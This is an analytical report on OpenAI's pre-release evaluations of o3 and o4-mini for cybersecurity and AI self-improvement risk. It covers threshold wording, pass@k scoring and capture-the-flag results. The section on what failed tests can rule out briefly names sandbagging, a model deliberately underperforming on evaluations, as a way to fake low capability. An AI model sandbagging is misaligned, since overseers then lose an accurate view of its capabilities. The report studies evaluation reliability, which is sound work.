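# Cybersecurity and AI self-improvement verdicts for OpenAI o3 and o4-mini

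## What did OpenAI decide about o3 and o4-mini?

OpenAI released the AI models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. Before the release, it tested whether either model could contribute to severe harm in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, computer hacking, and the acceleration of AI research. It concluded that neither model reached the level it calls "High" in any area, and it released both without the formal safeguards that a High verdict would have required.

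The verdicts on hacking and on AI research rested on seven tests, mostly puzzles, simulated networks and coding tasks. But OpenAI defines the High level by what a model could cause in the world, such as larger-scale cyberattacks or faster research. The reliability of the verdicts therefore depends on how well the test scores predict those effects.

### The two models

Both models belong to OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, which write out a long internal chain of thought before they answer. In the system card, a technical document released with the models, OpenAI (2025) attributes this ability to large-scale reinforcement learning. In this method, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The models learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes.

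The main novelty of o3 and o4-mini was their use of tools. They could search the web, run Python code, analyse files and images, and chain many such steps together. OpenAI (2025) explains in its launch announcement that it also used reinforcement learning to teach the models when and how to use tools. At the time, o3 was the company's most powerful reasoning model, while o4-mini was smaller and cheaper to run. Developers and subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro and Team plans got both models on the first day, and free users could try o4-mini. Neither model is still available in ChatGPT.

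Tools matter a good deal for the two verdicts because a model that can run a command, read the output and try again can attempt hacking or programming work itself, rather than only advise the person doing it.

### The Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for testing its models for capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in December 2023. It published version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025 and released o3 and o4-mini the next day, the first release under the new rules.

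Version 2 has three Tracked Categories: Biological and Chemical, Cybersecurity, and AI Self-improvement. OpenAI measures these areas of capability at every release the policy covers. It previously included AI Self-improvement in a broader category, Model Autonomy, which also covered a model's ability to act alone for long stretches or to copy itself and survive.

Each category has two thresholds. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of risk and needs safeguards during development too. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had earlier said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, a label that Version 2 dropped. Under the new rules, OpenAI can release a High model once it judges the safeguards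 adequate.

The policy covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and names o3 as an example. OpenAI has some discretion over which models count as "frontier". Goldman and Kahn noted that it had released GPT-4.1 that same week without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model.

OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, when it designated its model Astra as the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, it had announced that it would revise the framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

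### From test scores to a verdict

Before release, OpenAI runs a set of scalable evaluations on every model the policy covers. These are automated tests whose scores are a proxy for the capability OpenAI cares about. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI automates the tests partly because it can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and testing has to keep up.

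Deep dives are slower, more expensive checks of whether the automated tests' findings hold up. They can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies, assessments by independent evaluators, or anything else the reviewers ask for.

OpenAI's staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to read them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The SAG can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not if the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI wants the SAG to use "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about how sound the tests are, rather than rely on the scores alone.

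SAG's findings are recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions and can act without SAG's participation. The same person appoints SAG's members and chair. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the decisions, and the board can reverse them. SAG may seek independent opinions, but no outside body has a vote.

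Outsiders did test these two models. OpenAI gave early access to METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks; Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems; the security firm Pattern Labs; and government institutes in the United States and Britain. OpenAI does not call any of this work a deep dive in the system card, or say whether SAG asked for one.

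### The tests behind the two verdicts

| Category | Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Capture-the-flag challenges | Solve self-contained security puzzles, over 100 in all, by recovering a hidden string (the flag) |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber range | Carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated computer network, in two scenarios |
| AI Self-improvement | Research engineer interviews | Answer 97 multiple-choice and 18 coding questions based on OpenAI's job interviews |
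| AI Self-improvement | SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real software projects |
| AI Self-improvement | OpenAI PRs | Reproduce changes that OpenAI employees made to the company's internal code |
| AI Self-improvement | SWE-Lancer | Do freelance programming jobs, or pick the best of several proposed solutions |
| AI Self-improvement | PaperBench | Replicate 20 AI research papers from scratch |

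OpenAI ran automated tests throughout training and again on the launch candidates, the versions of o3 and o4-mini it intended to release. A rollout is one complete attempt by a model at a task. A model can fail on one rollout and succeed on the next, so OpenAI reports many results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k rollouts succeeds.

The choice of k makes a large difference to the score. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that solves a given puzzle one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@12 of about 72%. OpenAI used pass@12 for the capture-the-flag challenges and for the cyber range runs in which the model had no solution code. It used pass@1 for SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer and PaperBench. This difference can reasonably be defended, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success and will usually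 recognise it, whereas a programmer with twelve candidate repairs still has to work out which one is right.

OpenAI calculates its 95% confidence intervals for pass@1 by resampling a model's attempts at the same problems. This method accounts for chance variation between attempts but not all of the variation between problems, and OpenAI warns that the intervals can be too narrow when a test has very few problems.

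Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance. Much of it depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act over many steps. OpenAI also tested helpful-only models, internal versions trained to comply even with unsafe requests, so that refusals would not hide capability. The company says a test should approximate everything the relevant adversary could get out of the model, using the highest settings and best scaffolds available. It still treats its results as a lower bound, because longer rollouts, further training or a different scaffold might bring out more.

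Contamination pushes scores the other way, inflating them because the model has seen the answers or can look them up. Web browsing makes this worse, and for several of the tests OpenAI plotted only results from models without browsing.

### The verdicts and OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) found that o3 and o4-mini were both below the High threshold in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It reached the same conclusion for the biological and chemical category, though OpenAI thought its models were "on the cusp" of the threshold there.

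The cyber threshold is roughly whether a model removes the bottlenecks that keep hacking operations from scaling up. OpenAI reached its verdict because neither model did well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the hardest kind, and neither could complete a cyber range scenario unless OpenAI gave it part of the solution code. OpenAI concluded that the models did not pose "a high autonomous operations risk", though it noted that both were more capable in autonomous cyber operations than anything it had released before.

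The range result is easier to check than the challenge result, because failing every unassisted scenario is a clear failure whatever the pass mark. OpenAI said neither model could "sufficiently succeed" on the challenges, but did not disclose what score would have been sufficient.

A model reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect is comparable to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. OpenAI accepted that the SWE-bench Verified results showed the models could competently carry out well-specified coding tasks, but it considered such tasks much simpler than the work of a competent autonomous research assistant. The models did poorly on tests of "more real-world or open-ended tasks", which in OpenAI's view suggested that they lacked the capabilities for a High classification.

 

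OpenAI presents this conclusion as an inference rather than a measurement of the threshold, and none of the five tests had a researcher working alongside the model. OpenAI also didn't specify which tests it counted as closer to real work. Its overview of the tests applies the label "real-world" to SWE-bench Verified as well, though it set that test aside as too simple.

### What a High verdict would have required

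If OpenAI had rated the models High in cybersecurity, it would have had to meet its High standard for security controls, which protect a model and the systems around it. These controls include strict limits on access, several layers of defence, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits.

OpenAI would also have needed safeguards against misuse before releasing the model publicly. It could have argued that users cannot extract the dangerous capability because the model reliably refuses, that monitoring would catch attackers before they did harm on an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people have access.

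Large-scale use inside the company would have called for safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model itself would act harmfully against its developers' intentions. OpenAI could have cited evidence that the model consistently follows human values or instructions, that human and automated oversight would stop it from doing harm, or that it lacks the means to do harm.

For self-improvement, OpenAI lists only security controls. It reasons that at High, AI may be starting to speed up AI research, and that by then the company should have made significant progress on the larger safety and security investments that Critical would require. If a model rated High in any category can also pursue a long series of actions without human direction, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible further response.

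Only cybersecurity's own list of requirements includes safeguards against misalignment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, "especially for cyber". Setting the cyber threshold too high, or failing to detect that a model has reached it, delays more protections than the same mistake would in self-improvement.

OpenAI may also loosen its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. Critics interviewed by Goldman and Kahn, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, saw this as a race to the bottom.

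Neither o3 nor o4-mini reached High, so OpenAI did not have to produce a Safeguards Report for the release. The report would have described the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the remaining risk. SAG would then have judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI still put some protections in place, including monitoring for serious cyber threats and further investment in its own security, but the framework did not require it to show SAG that they were enough.

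## What do the two High thresholds say, and what would show that a model had reached them?

OpenAI defines each High threshold in a single sentence, without a test score. The cybersecurity threshold concerns what attackers could do with a model, and the self-improvement threshold concerns how much more OpenAI's own researchers would get done. Several words in these definitions have more than one plausible reading, and the choice affects what would count as evidence.

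### The cybersecurity threshold

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says a model could do this by automating operations end to end "against reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

A bottleneck here is whatever now limits the number of attacks. In 2023 OpenAI suggested that one such limit may be the skill of carrying out a cyberattack, which is scarce and mostly learned from experience. In Version 2, it describes the harm as more attacks of existing kinds, enough to upset the balance between offence and defence. The most direct evidence would therefore be about attackers. It might be a small group running far more intrusions than its size used to allow, or a trial in which only some hackers have the model. A score for a model working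 alone is less direct evidence. OpenAI doesn't say how far a bottleneck must ease before it counts as removed.

OpenAI introduces the two routes with the word "including", so the list is open-ended. Read literally, the threshold could be met by a model that automated neither, if it made skilled hackers so fast that their scarcity stopped mattering. The 2023 framework covered something similar at its Medium level, which a model reached if it made human operators much more productive at key tasks, for example by more than halving the time needed. Version 2 has no such measure. In practice OpenAI seems to treat the list as closed. *Deep research*, OpenAI's safety page about its research agent, drops "including" when it summarizes the thresholds and describes the model as removing bottlenecks "by automating" one of the two things. Both of the cyber tests of o3 and o4-mini also had the model work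 alone. To rule out High under the broader reading, OpenAI would have had to time human operators with and without the models.

"Reasonably hardened" has no definition. A hardened target is one whose owner has strengthened its defences. In 2023 OpenAI's example of an exploit (a working way to take advantage of a flaw) against a hardened platform was one that takes over an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything. The Critical threshold refers to "hardened targets" with no qualifier, so "reasonably hardened" ought to mean something easier, perhaps an ordinary company's network with up-to-date software and someone watching the alerts. Repeated unaided success on networks like these would be good evidence for the end-to-end route. Success on an undefended network would be much weaker evidence, though failure there would be significant evidence against it.

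It is also unclear how much human help "automating" allows. The 2023 definition of High required the model to work "without human intervention", but let a person give it a detailed strategy first. Version 2 drops both provisions at High and keeps "without human intervention" for Critical, which suggests some help is acceptable at High. If so, both the unaided cyber range runs and those in which OpenAI gave the models a rough plan are relevant to the threshold.

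The vulnerability route to High requires a model to exploit flaws as well as find them. "Operationally relevant" presumably excludes flaws that no attacker would bother with, because hardly anyone runs the software or the access is worthless. Zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, appear only under Critical, so a model that reliably found unpatched systems and broke into them through published flaws could arguably reach High. Puzzles with planted flaws give indirect evidence of this ability, but the best evidence would be working exploits against current, widely used software, produced with little human help and cheaply enough to be worthwhile for an attacker.

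The two routes are joined by "or", so either is enough for High, and a below-High verdict requires ruling out both. Evidence about one doesn't carry over to the other, because a model may be bad at navigating a network and still be very good at finding flaws in code it is given. Doubts about the two routes can also add up. If a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can manage each route, the chance that it can manage at least one is between 10% and 20%, depending on how strongly the two abilities are correlated.

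OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* uses the cyber range to test end-to-end operations, so the evidence on the vulnerability route to the High cybersecurity threshold comes mostly from the capture-the-flag challenges. The models did much better on those than on the range.

### The AI self-improvement threshold

A model reaches High in AI self-improvement if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher" an assistant who is "a highly performant mid-career research engineer", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024.

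The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the model only has to give as much help in total as the assistant would, which takes much less capability than doing the assistant's job. A model might never finish an engineer's project and still save everybody enough time on small tasks to have an equivalent impact. A model could also match the engineer at coding but add little, if the researchers spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

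How much a model speeds up research depends on how much of the work is coding, as well as on how well the model codes. If coding takes up a share f of a researcher's time and a model makes coding s times faster, the researcher's work as a whole goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s). A model that doubles coding speed makes someone who codes for 30% of the week about 18% faster overall, and someone who codes for 80% of it about 67% faster, though its score on a coding test is the same in both cases. This threshold concerns the model's effect on an organisation that uses it, which a coding test does not measure.

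Evidence of impact would have to come from inside the company. OpenAI could randomly allow the model on some research tasks and forbid it on others, then compare how long the tasks take. It could also compare teams that have the model with teams that have an extra engineer.

The threshold refers to "every OpenAI researcher", so a large gain for one team that writes a lot of code shouldn't be enough, unless OpenAI means an average across the staff, which the wording leaves open. Records of use and output from the whole research staff would help show whether the gain was broad enough.

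The standard of comparison is the assistant described in the threshold, a good engineer with some years of experience who presumably builds and runs experiments that somebody else has chosen. If so, the model needs no research ideas of its own. A fair comparison would give the model and such engineers the same assignments over several weeks, and ask researchers to rate the results without knowing who produced them. OpenAI's interview questions are a much more limited test. OpenAI notes that they represent about an hour of work, while real research projects take from a month to more than a year.

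The threshold compares each model with a fixed 2024 baseline. If OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, a long series of modest gains might never cross the threshold. But the baseline also excludes gains made before 2024. Mowshowitz thought that with a 2021 baseline, AI would already have been very close to High in April 2025, and he asked why the baseline should be 2024. He also found it odd that OpenAI hadn't expressed the threshold as a percentage speed-up, and guessed that giving everyone a strong assistant would speed up work by roughly 50% to 100%.

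A percentage would at least give assessors a figure to check. Currently, an assessor needs a record of how productive OpenAI's researchers were in 2024, which the framework doesn't include, and must then separate the model's contribution from that of new colleagues and larger computers.

### Critical, and the levels of 2023

The table paraphrases the two versions. In 2023, OpenAI placed AI research in the model autonomy category and also had a Low level and an earlier version of Critical.

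| Level | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Medium (2023) | Makes human operators much more productive at key tasks | Completes well-specified coding tasks on a standalone or toy codebase, or chains varied actions and acquires resources |
| High (2023) | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets alone, or carries out whole operations from a detailed strategy | Completes novel, open-ended machine-learning tasks in a production codebase, as a significant step towards self-improvement |
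| High (2025) | Removes bottlenecks to scaling operations, including by either automated route | Has the impact of an engineer assistant for every OpenAI researcher |
| Critical (2025) | Develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems alone, or devises and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal | Fully automates AI research |

The cyber Critical threshold is more demanding than the High threshold, but it is in one way easier to test because it describes things the model does. An assessor could give a model a set of hardened systems and count the working exploits it produces.

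For self-improvement, OpenAI gives two signs that a model has reached the Critical threshold. One is a research-scientist agent better than any human. The other is a jump between model generations, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. The second sign is also an effect on the organisation, but OpenAI quantifies it. Mowshowitz calculated that at OpenAI's example pace of four weeks per generation, the company would already have gone through at least three generations before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. He accepts that OpenAI means this sign only as a backstop.

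Mowshowitz still worries that High is too high. He considers the cyber thresholds reworded but essentially unchanged, which is true of the two-part structure, but the details of High mostly became less demanding. "Hardened" became "reasonably hardened", high-value exploits became operationally relevant vulnerabilities, and OpenAI dropped the ban on human intervention. It doesn't explain these changes in its change log. If the wording matters, a model could reach the 2025 version of High while falling short of the 2023 one.

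The High threshold for AI self-improvement changed more than the one for cybersecurity, because OpenAI replaced a description of tasks with a description of impact. The 2023 framework's example of a High-level task was a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) from OpenAI's own work. One of OpenAI's tests had models reproduce such pull requests, so it closely matched the threshold.

OpenAI was still using the old levels in January 2025, when it released o3-mini. The *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) rated it Low in cybersecurity and Medium in model autonomy, the first model to reach Medium in that category. It reached Medium because of its results on SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing real software, and missed High because it did poorly on tests of real-world machine-learning research. In April, OpenAI gave almost the same reason for keeping o3 and o4-mini below High,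 although the definition of High had changed. Poor results on research tasks were direct evidence that a model was below the old threshold, but they are only indirect evidence that it is below the new one.

Version 2 also drops the Low and Medium levels because, the company said, they played no operational part in its work. The line between Medium and High, which is the one that matters for release, did not move. But readers lost one way to see how close a model had come to High. They could learn that o3-mini was Low in cybersecurity, but they learn only that o3 was below High. Mowshowitz regretted the change for this reason.

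### What a failed test can rule out

Both verdicts are what safety researchers call inability arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this kind of argument as the claim that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, gives a version for hacking. A developer identifies how harm could occur, derives tasks that stand in for the harmful work, chooses the test conditions, and connects the results to the original claim. A mistake at any step can invalidate the conclusion.

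Failing a test is stronger evidence that a model falls short of a threshold when the test is easy. If a capability requires success at a task, a model that fails the task lacks the capability, but a model that passes may lack it too. This is why OpenAI could treat good results on SWE-bench Verified as inconclusive and failure on a simple simulated network as reassuring. OpenAI says it included the simpler of its two network scenarios to get "a stronger lower bound of capability", and solving it would have shown a minimum level of skill. Neither model solved it without solution code, so the scenario instead contributed to the verdict as evidence of an upper limit on their capability.

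That inference assumes, among other things, that a model able to do the real work could also do the task. This may be false if the task is easier in most respects but harder in one. For example, OpenAI built its test networks around a particular line of attack, whereas a real network may have several ways in.

The failure also has to come from a lack of ability. o3-mini scored 0% when OpenAI tested whether it could reproduce employees' code changes. OpenAI suspected that the tool-use format caused much of the trouble, since the model kept trying to call a tool that didn't exist. The score is therefore very weak evidence about whether the model could write the code. Refusals can also lower scores, as can sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than in real use.

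A test also has to include enough attempts. OpenAI made 30 attempts at its harder network scenario in each set-up. A model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts would fail all 30 about one time in five (0.95^30 ≈ 0.21), but an attacker who made 100 attempts with it would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Finally, the result has to stay true after release, when users may build better scaffolds than the testers had. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on the model's capability, but a below-High verdict needs an upper bound. Evaluators usually address this with a margin. They estimate how much the results could improve with better elicitation, and require the model to stay below the threshold even then. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account, but doesn't say how. It comes closest to a margin in its plans for sandbagging, where one option is to use "a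 conservative upper bound" on the model's true capability.

Passing a test harder than the threshold would be strong evidence that a model had reached it, but failing one proves little. This is a serious problem for the self-improvement verdict, which relied on poor results in the more open-ended tests. An assistant arguably doesn't have to replicate a research paper from scratch to be useful. If Mowshowitz is right that the threshold is about total help, a model could fail at most such projects and still reach High. The poor scores don't rule this out, but they make it less likely, because a model that can't finish a project probably leaves much of the work to the researcher.

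OpenAI later became more cautious about ruling out a capability level, treating doubt as a reason for precautions. In August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. The company tightened security and paused some internal uses of the model while testing continued. Version 2 is less cautious by default, because it allows SAG to find that a model is below a threshold based on low scores alone.

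### Judgement or a pass mark?

The thresholds are worded so loosely that the verdict depends heavily on who interprets them. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI doesn't say what hacking results would indicate dangerous capabilities. Without that information, outsiders can check the scores but not whether they support the verdict.

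Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined how binding the framework is. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object lets people do, to sort the framework's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. They also compared its coverage with a catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk. They concluded that the framework requests evaluation of a small minority of these risks and demands evaluation of none, encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities, and allows the chief executive to override SAG.

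The finding about the chief executive follows directly from the text, but the others need some qualification. Coggins and colleagues say a policy "demands" something only if nobody can work around it. Hardly any voluntary company policy could meet that standard, so this result would probably hold for other companies' policies too. Their evidence that OpenAI encourages release at Medium is mainly that it deleted the word, and the 2023 version already permitted such releases. They acknowledge that they studied one company's policy and left out its interaction with regulation. Their analysis still matters for the two High verdicts because it shows that nothing in the framework would force a different outcome if SAG or the chief executive read a vague phrase generously.

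There is still a reasonable case for OpenAI's use of holistic judgement. Tests go out of date quickly. For example, o3 and o4-mini scored almost perfectly on the coding questions from OpenAI's interviews, so those questions can no longer separate one strong model from another. Answers also leak, and grading software has bugs. A fixed pass mark would commit the company to acting on a score even after the test had stopped being informative, and would give developers a target to stay just below. A threshold that describes real-world effects remains usable when the tests change. Holistic judgement also lets reviewers call a model High before it reaches the pass mark, if they have other grounds for concern. Even Mowshowitz, who trusts OpenAI's leadership very little, agrees that the company shouldn't commit to a fixed set of tests. He wanted the framework to explain why OpenAI chose its current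 tests and what they might miss.

Judgement of this kind depends on good faith. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, also by Mowshowitz, remarked that the 2023 version relied on people "honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics", and the same is true of Version 2. Publishing the indicative thresholds before testing would reduce that dependence, because SAG could still depart from them but would have to say why.

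## What did the capture-the-flag hacking challenges show?

Capture-the-flag challenges are puzzles from hacking competitions, and they were the main evidence on the vulnerability route. With 12 attempts at each challenge, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level ones and o4-mini solved 41%. OpenAI considered these results too low for High.

### How the test worked

OpenAI picked over 100 publicly available challenges of five kinds. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent in real hacking.

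| Kind | What the solver has to do | Nearest real task |
|---|---|---|
| Web exploitation | Attack a vulnerable program over a network until it runs the solver's own code | Breaking into a website or online service |
| Reverse engineering | Take apart a supplied program to find the flaw that gives up the flag | Finding flaws in software without its source code |
| Binary and network exploitation | Find inputs that make a running program misbehave and reveal the flag | Writing an exploit for an application or server |
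| Cryptography | Decrypt the flag, or get past a remote system that guards it with cryptography | Breaking badly designed encryption |
| Miscellaneous | Anything from general problem-solving to advanced security techniques | Varies |

An OpenAI cybersecurity expert sorted the challenges into high-school, collegiate and professional levels, according to the knowledge and skill each seemed to need. Every collegiate and professional challenge, and most of the high-school ones, had to involve at least two exploitation steps and not be solvable by copying from a textbook. When it tested o3-mini in January 2025, OpenAI said that it did not use the high-school challenges in any risk evaluation, so results at the two upper levels matter more for judging risk.

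The levels are one person's estimate of how hard the challenges are for humans, and the professional challenges aren't always harder for models. For example, o3-mini solved 21% of the challenges at each of the two upper levels.

The models worked in Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with common hacking tools. A harness let them run those tools and type other commands. OpenAI published results only for runs without web browsing, and calculated pass@12 from 16 rollouts on each challenge.

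### The scores

OpenAI found that both models did much better than its earlier o-series models, and attributed this to better tool use and an ability to make use of long rollouts. The table shows their scores alongside those of earlier OpenAI models. Deep research is a research agent that OpenAI released in February 2025. It ran on an early version of o3 tuned for browsing.

| Model | High-school | Collegiate | Professional | Cyber rating |
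|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50% | 25% | 16% | Low |
| o1 | 46% | 13% | 13% | Low |
| o3-mini | 61% | 21% | 21% | Low |
| GPT-4.5 | 53% | 16% | 2% | Low |
| Deep research, no browsing | 82% | 55% | 47% | Medium |
| Deep research, browsing | 92% | 91% | 70% | Medium |
| o4-mini | 80% | 55% | 41% | Below High |
| o3 | 89% | 68% | 59% | Below High |

The jump from o3-mini to o3 is too large to be an artifact of the test, but smaller differences in the table may not mean much. The o1 and o1-preview scores come from slightly older versions of the challenge set, and OpenAI later fixed start-up problems and other bugs in fewer than 10% of the challenges. A still earlier version, which OpenAI used to test GPT-4o, had 172 challenges in four categories.

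The models may also have had different amounts of time. OpenAI allowed o1 and o3-mini up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt but states no limit for o3 and o4-mini. If it let the newer models work longer, part of the gain came from the test conditions rather than the models.

OpenAI also doesn't say how many challenges there are at each level. If about 40 were professional-level, o3's 59% score would have a standard error of roughly 8 percentage points from the choice of challenges alone.

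For comparison, GPT-4.5 solved 2% of the professional challenges when OpenAI tested it in February 2025. It was OpenAI's largest language model at the time and knew more about the world than its predecessors, but it lacked the o-series training in reasoning. Its knowledge was evidently not enough, because a model also has to plan, run commands and recover from mistakes.

The challenges are public, so write-ups of their solutions may have contaminated a model's training data, and switching off browsing doesn't remove them. If memorised solutions explained most of o3's score, one might expect GPT-4.5 to have scored higher than 2%. This comparison is only suggestive, since a model may remember a solution and still lack the skill to carry it out.

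### What twelve attempts do to the score

o3's professional score of 59% is weak evidence of how often a single attempt succeeds, because OpenAI reports pass@12. If attempts are independent, a model that solves a challenge on 1% of attempts gets a pass@12 of about 11%, rising to 46% at 5% per attempt and 93% at 20%. So o3 could have reached 59% by solving 59% of the challenges every time and the rest never, or by solving every challenge on about 7% of attempts.

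OpenAI ran 16 attempts rather than 12, and the standard way to use the extra ones is to ask what share of all possible groups of 12 contains a success. With c successes in 16 attempts, the estimate is

pass@12 = 1 − C(16 − c, 12) / C(16, 12),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a single success this gives 1 − 455/1820 = 0.75, because a random group of 12 has a 12 in 16 chance of including the attempt that worked. Two successes give 0.95 and three give 0.99. One lucky attempt in 16 is therefore worth three quarters of a solved challenge.

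It isn't clear that OpenAI used this formula. It says it recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", which could mean that it ran several batches under different settings and kept the best one. That could inflate the score by an amount that nobody can calculate from the published figures. The phrase could also mean that OpenAI picked the best 12 of the 16 attempts, in which case a single success would count as a fully solved challenge and the metric would really be pass@16. For a challenge with a 5% success rate, that would raise the expected score from 46% to 56%. But the gap between pass@12 and pass@16 is never more than about 11 percentage points, so o3's professional pass@12 would still be near 50% or above.

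OpenAI gave single-attempt scores for its deep research agent but not for o3 or o4-mini. In the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the agent with browsing solved 29.6% of professional challenges on a single attempt and 70% within 12 attempts. After OpenAI removed the attempts in which the agent had found hints or solutions online, the single-attempt rate was 17.7%, within the margin of error of the rate without browsing.

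The agent probably solved about half the professional challenges fairly often, in more than a third of attempts, and almost never solved the others. If it had a 17.7% chance on every challenge, it would have solved about 90% of them at least once in 12 attempts, but without browsing it solved 47%.

If o3 followed the same pattern, most of its failures were on challenges it couldn't do in that set-up, and a few dozen more attempts would not have changed the score much. That makes the 41% it failed somewhat better evidence of a limit than the arithmetic alone suggests.

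Pass@12 suits the vulnerability route, because nobody notices failed attempts on a downloaded copy of a program. It overstates a model's ability more when the target is a live network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

### Was 59% too low for High?

OpenAI published no pass mark, but its earlier results set a lower limit on the mark as of February 2025. OpenAI said then that deep research with browsing fell short of the indicator for High, despite scoring 91% on collegiate and 70% on professional challenges. Those scores included attempts in which the agent looked up answers.

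If the professional score was the deciding one, the pass mark was above 70%. o3's 59% was well below that, so the April verdict is consistent with the February one. But OpenAI made the February assessment under the 2023 wording of High, which was mostly stricter, so one might expect a lower pass mark in April. OpenAI doesn't say whether it changed the mark.

It is easier to judge whether the models would have met the old Medium indicator. o3-mini scored 21% at both the collegiate and professional levels and was rated Low, while deep research without browsing scored 55% and 47% and met the Medium indicator. o3 beat deep research at every level, so it would almost certainly have met the indicator too. o4-mini matched deep research at the collegiate level but did slightly worse at the professional level, so it is less certain that it would have met the indicator.

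OpenAI reports that the launched deep research agent scored 70% on the professional challenges with browsing, and gives 47% without it. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman instead described the 70% as a score without internet access, and objected that it was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's view that its models couldn't succeed sufficiently at these challenges.

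He may have meant another version of deep research, which OpenAI tested before safety training. OpenAI adjusted that version's settings and tools by hand to improve its performance without browsing, and plotted the results without stating them in the text. If 70% is that version's score, an early form of o3 with some extra tuning beat the finished o3 by 11 points. The most likely explanation would be that the April test did not show everything o3 could do.

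Any comparison between the two models also assumes that they faced the same challenges. They probably faced the same or nearly the same ones, because OpenAI describes the two sets in almost identical words, gives the same approximate size, and reports rebuilding the set only after the release of o3. The February description differs slightly in that it also required each challenge to come with a rough solution guide or script. Assuming the challenges were the same, o3 improved on deep research by 13 points at collegiate level and 12 at professional level, with neither model browsing.

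OpenAI's own analysis gives good reason for its decision to leave browsing out. Removing the contaminated attempts lowered the agent's single-attempt success rate on collegiate challenges from 56.8% to 39% and eliminated its advantage over the version without browsing. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. A model might search for help mainly when it is stuck, which would make the remaining attempts the easier ones, and some of the attempts OpenAI removed might have succeeded without the hint.

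More importantly, real attackers can use the internet. Security researchers publish details of known flaws, often with working exploit code, and criminals can use them to break into unpatched systems. A model that looks up a puzzle's published solution and follows it is cheating on the test, but finding and adapting published exploits is part of real hacking. The scores without browsing don't measure this ability.

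### Which parts of the vulnerability route the challenges test

To solve the challenges, a model has to find a flaw and then exploit it, and the vulnerability route to High requires the same two steps. A model that could do neither would be very unlikely to reach High this way, so GPT-4.5's score of 2% is good evidence that it couldn't. But o3's score shows that it already had much of the basic skill, so its verdict depends on how much harder real targets are than the challenges.

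In February, OpenAI described some of the differences between these challenges and real operations. A contestant has one well-defined task, a hint about how to approach it, and nothing to lose by failing. The path to the flag is linear, and the contestant knows there is a flaw to find. In real operations, attackers chain several vulnerabilities over long sequences, work around defences, use their knowledge of the situation to decide what to do next, and separate important weaknesses from unimportant ones.

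These are good reasons not to equate a high score with the ability to run a whole campaign, but several of them matter much less for the vulnerability route. Someone studying a copy of a program on their own computer has no defences to evade and no long intrusion to manage. OpenAI's list therefore supports a below-High finding more strongly for end-to-end operations than for vulnerabilities.

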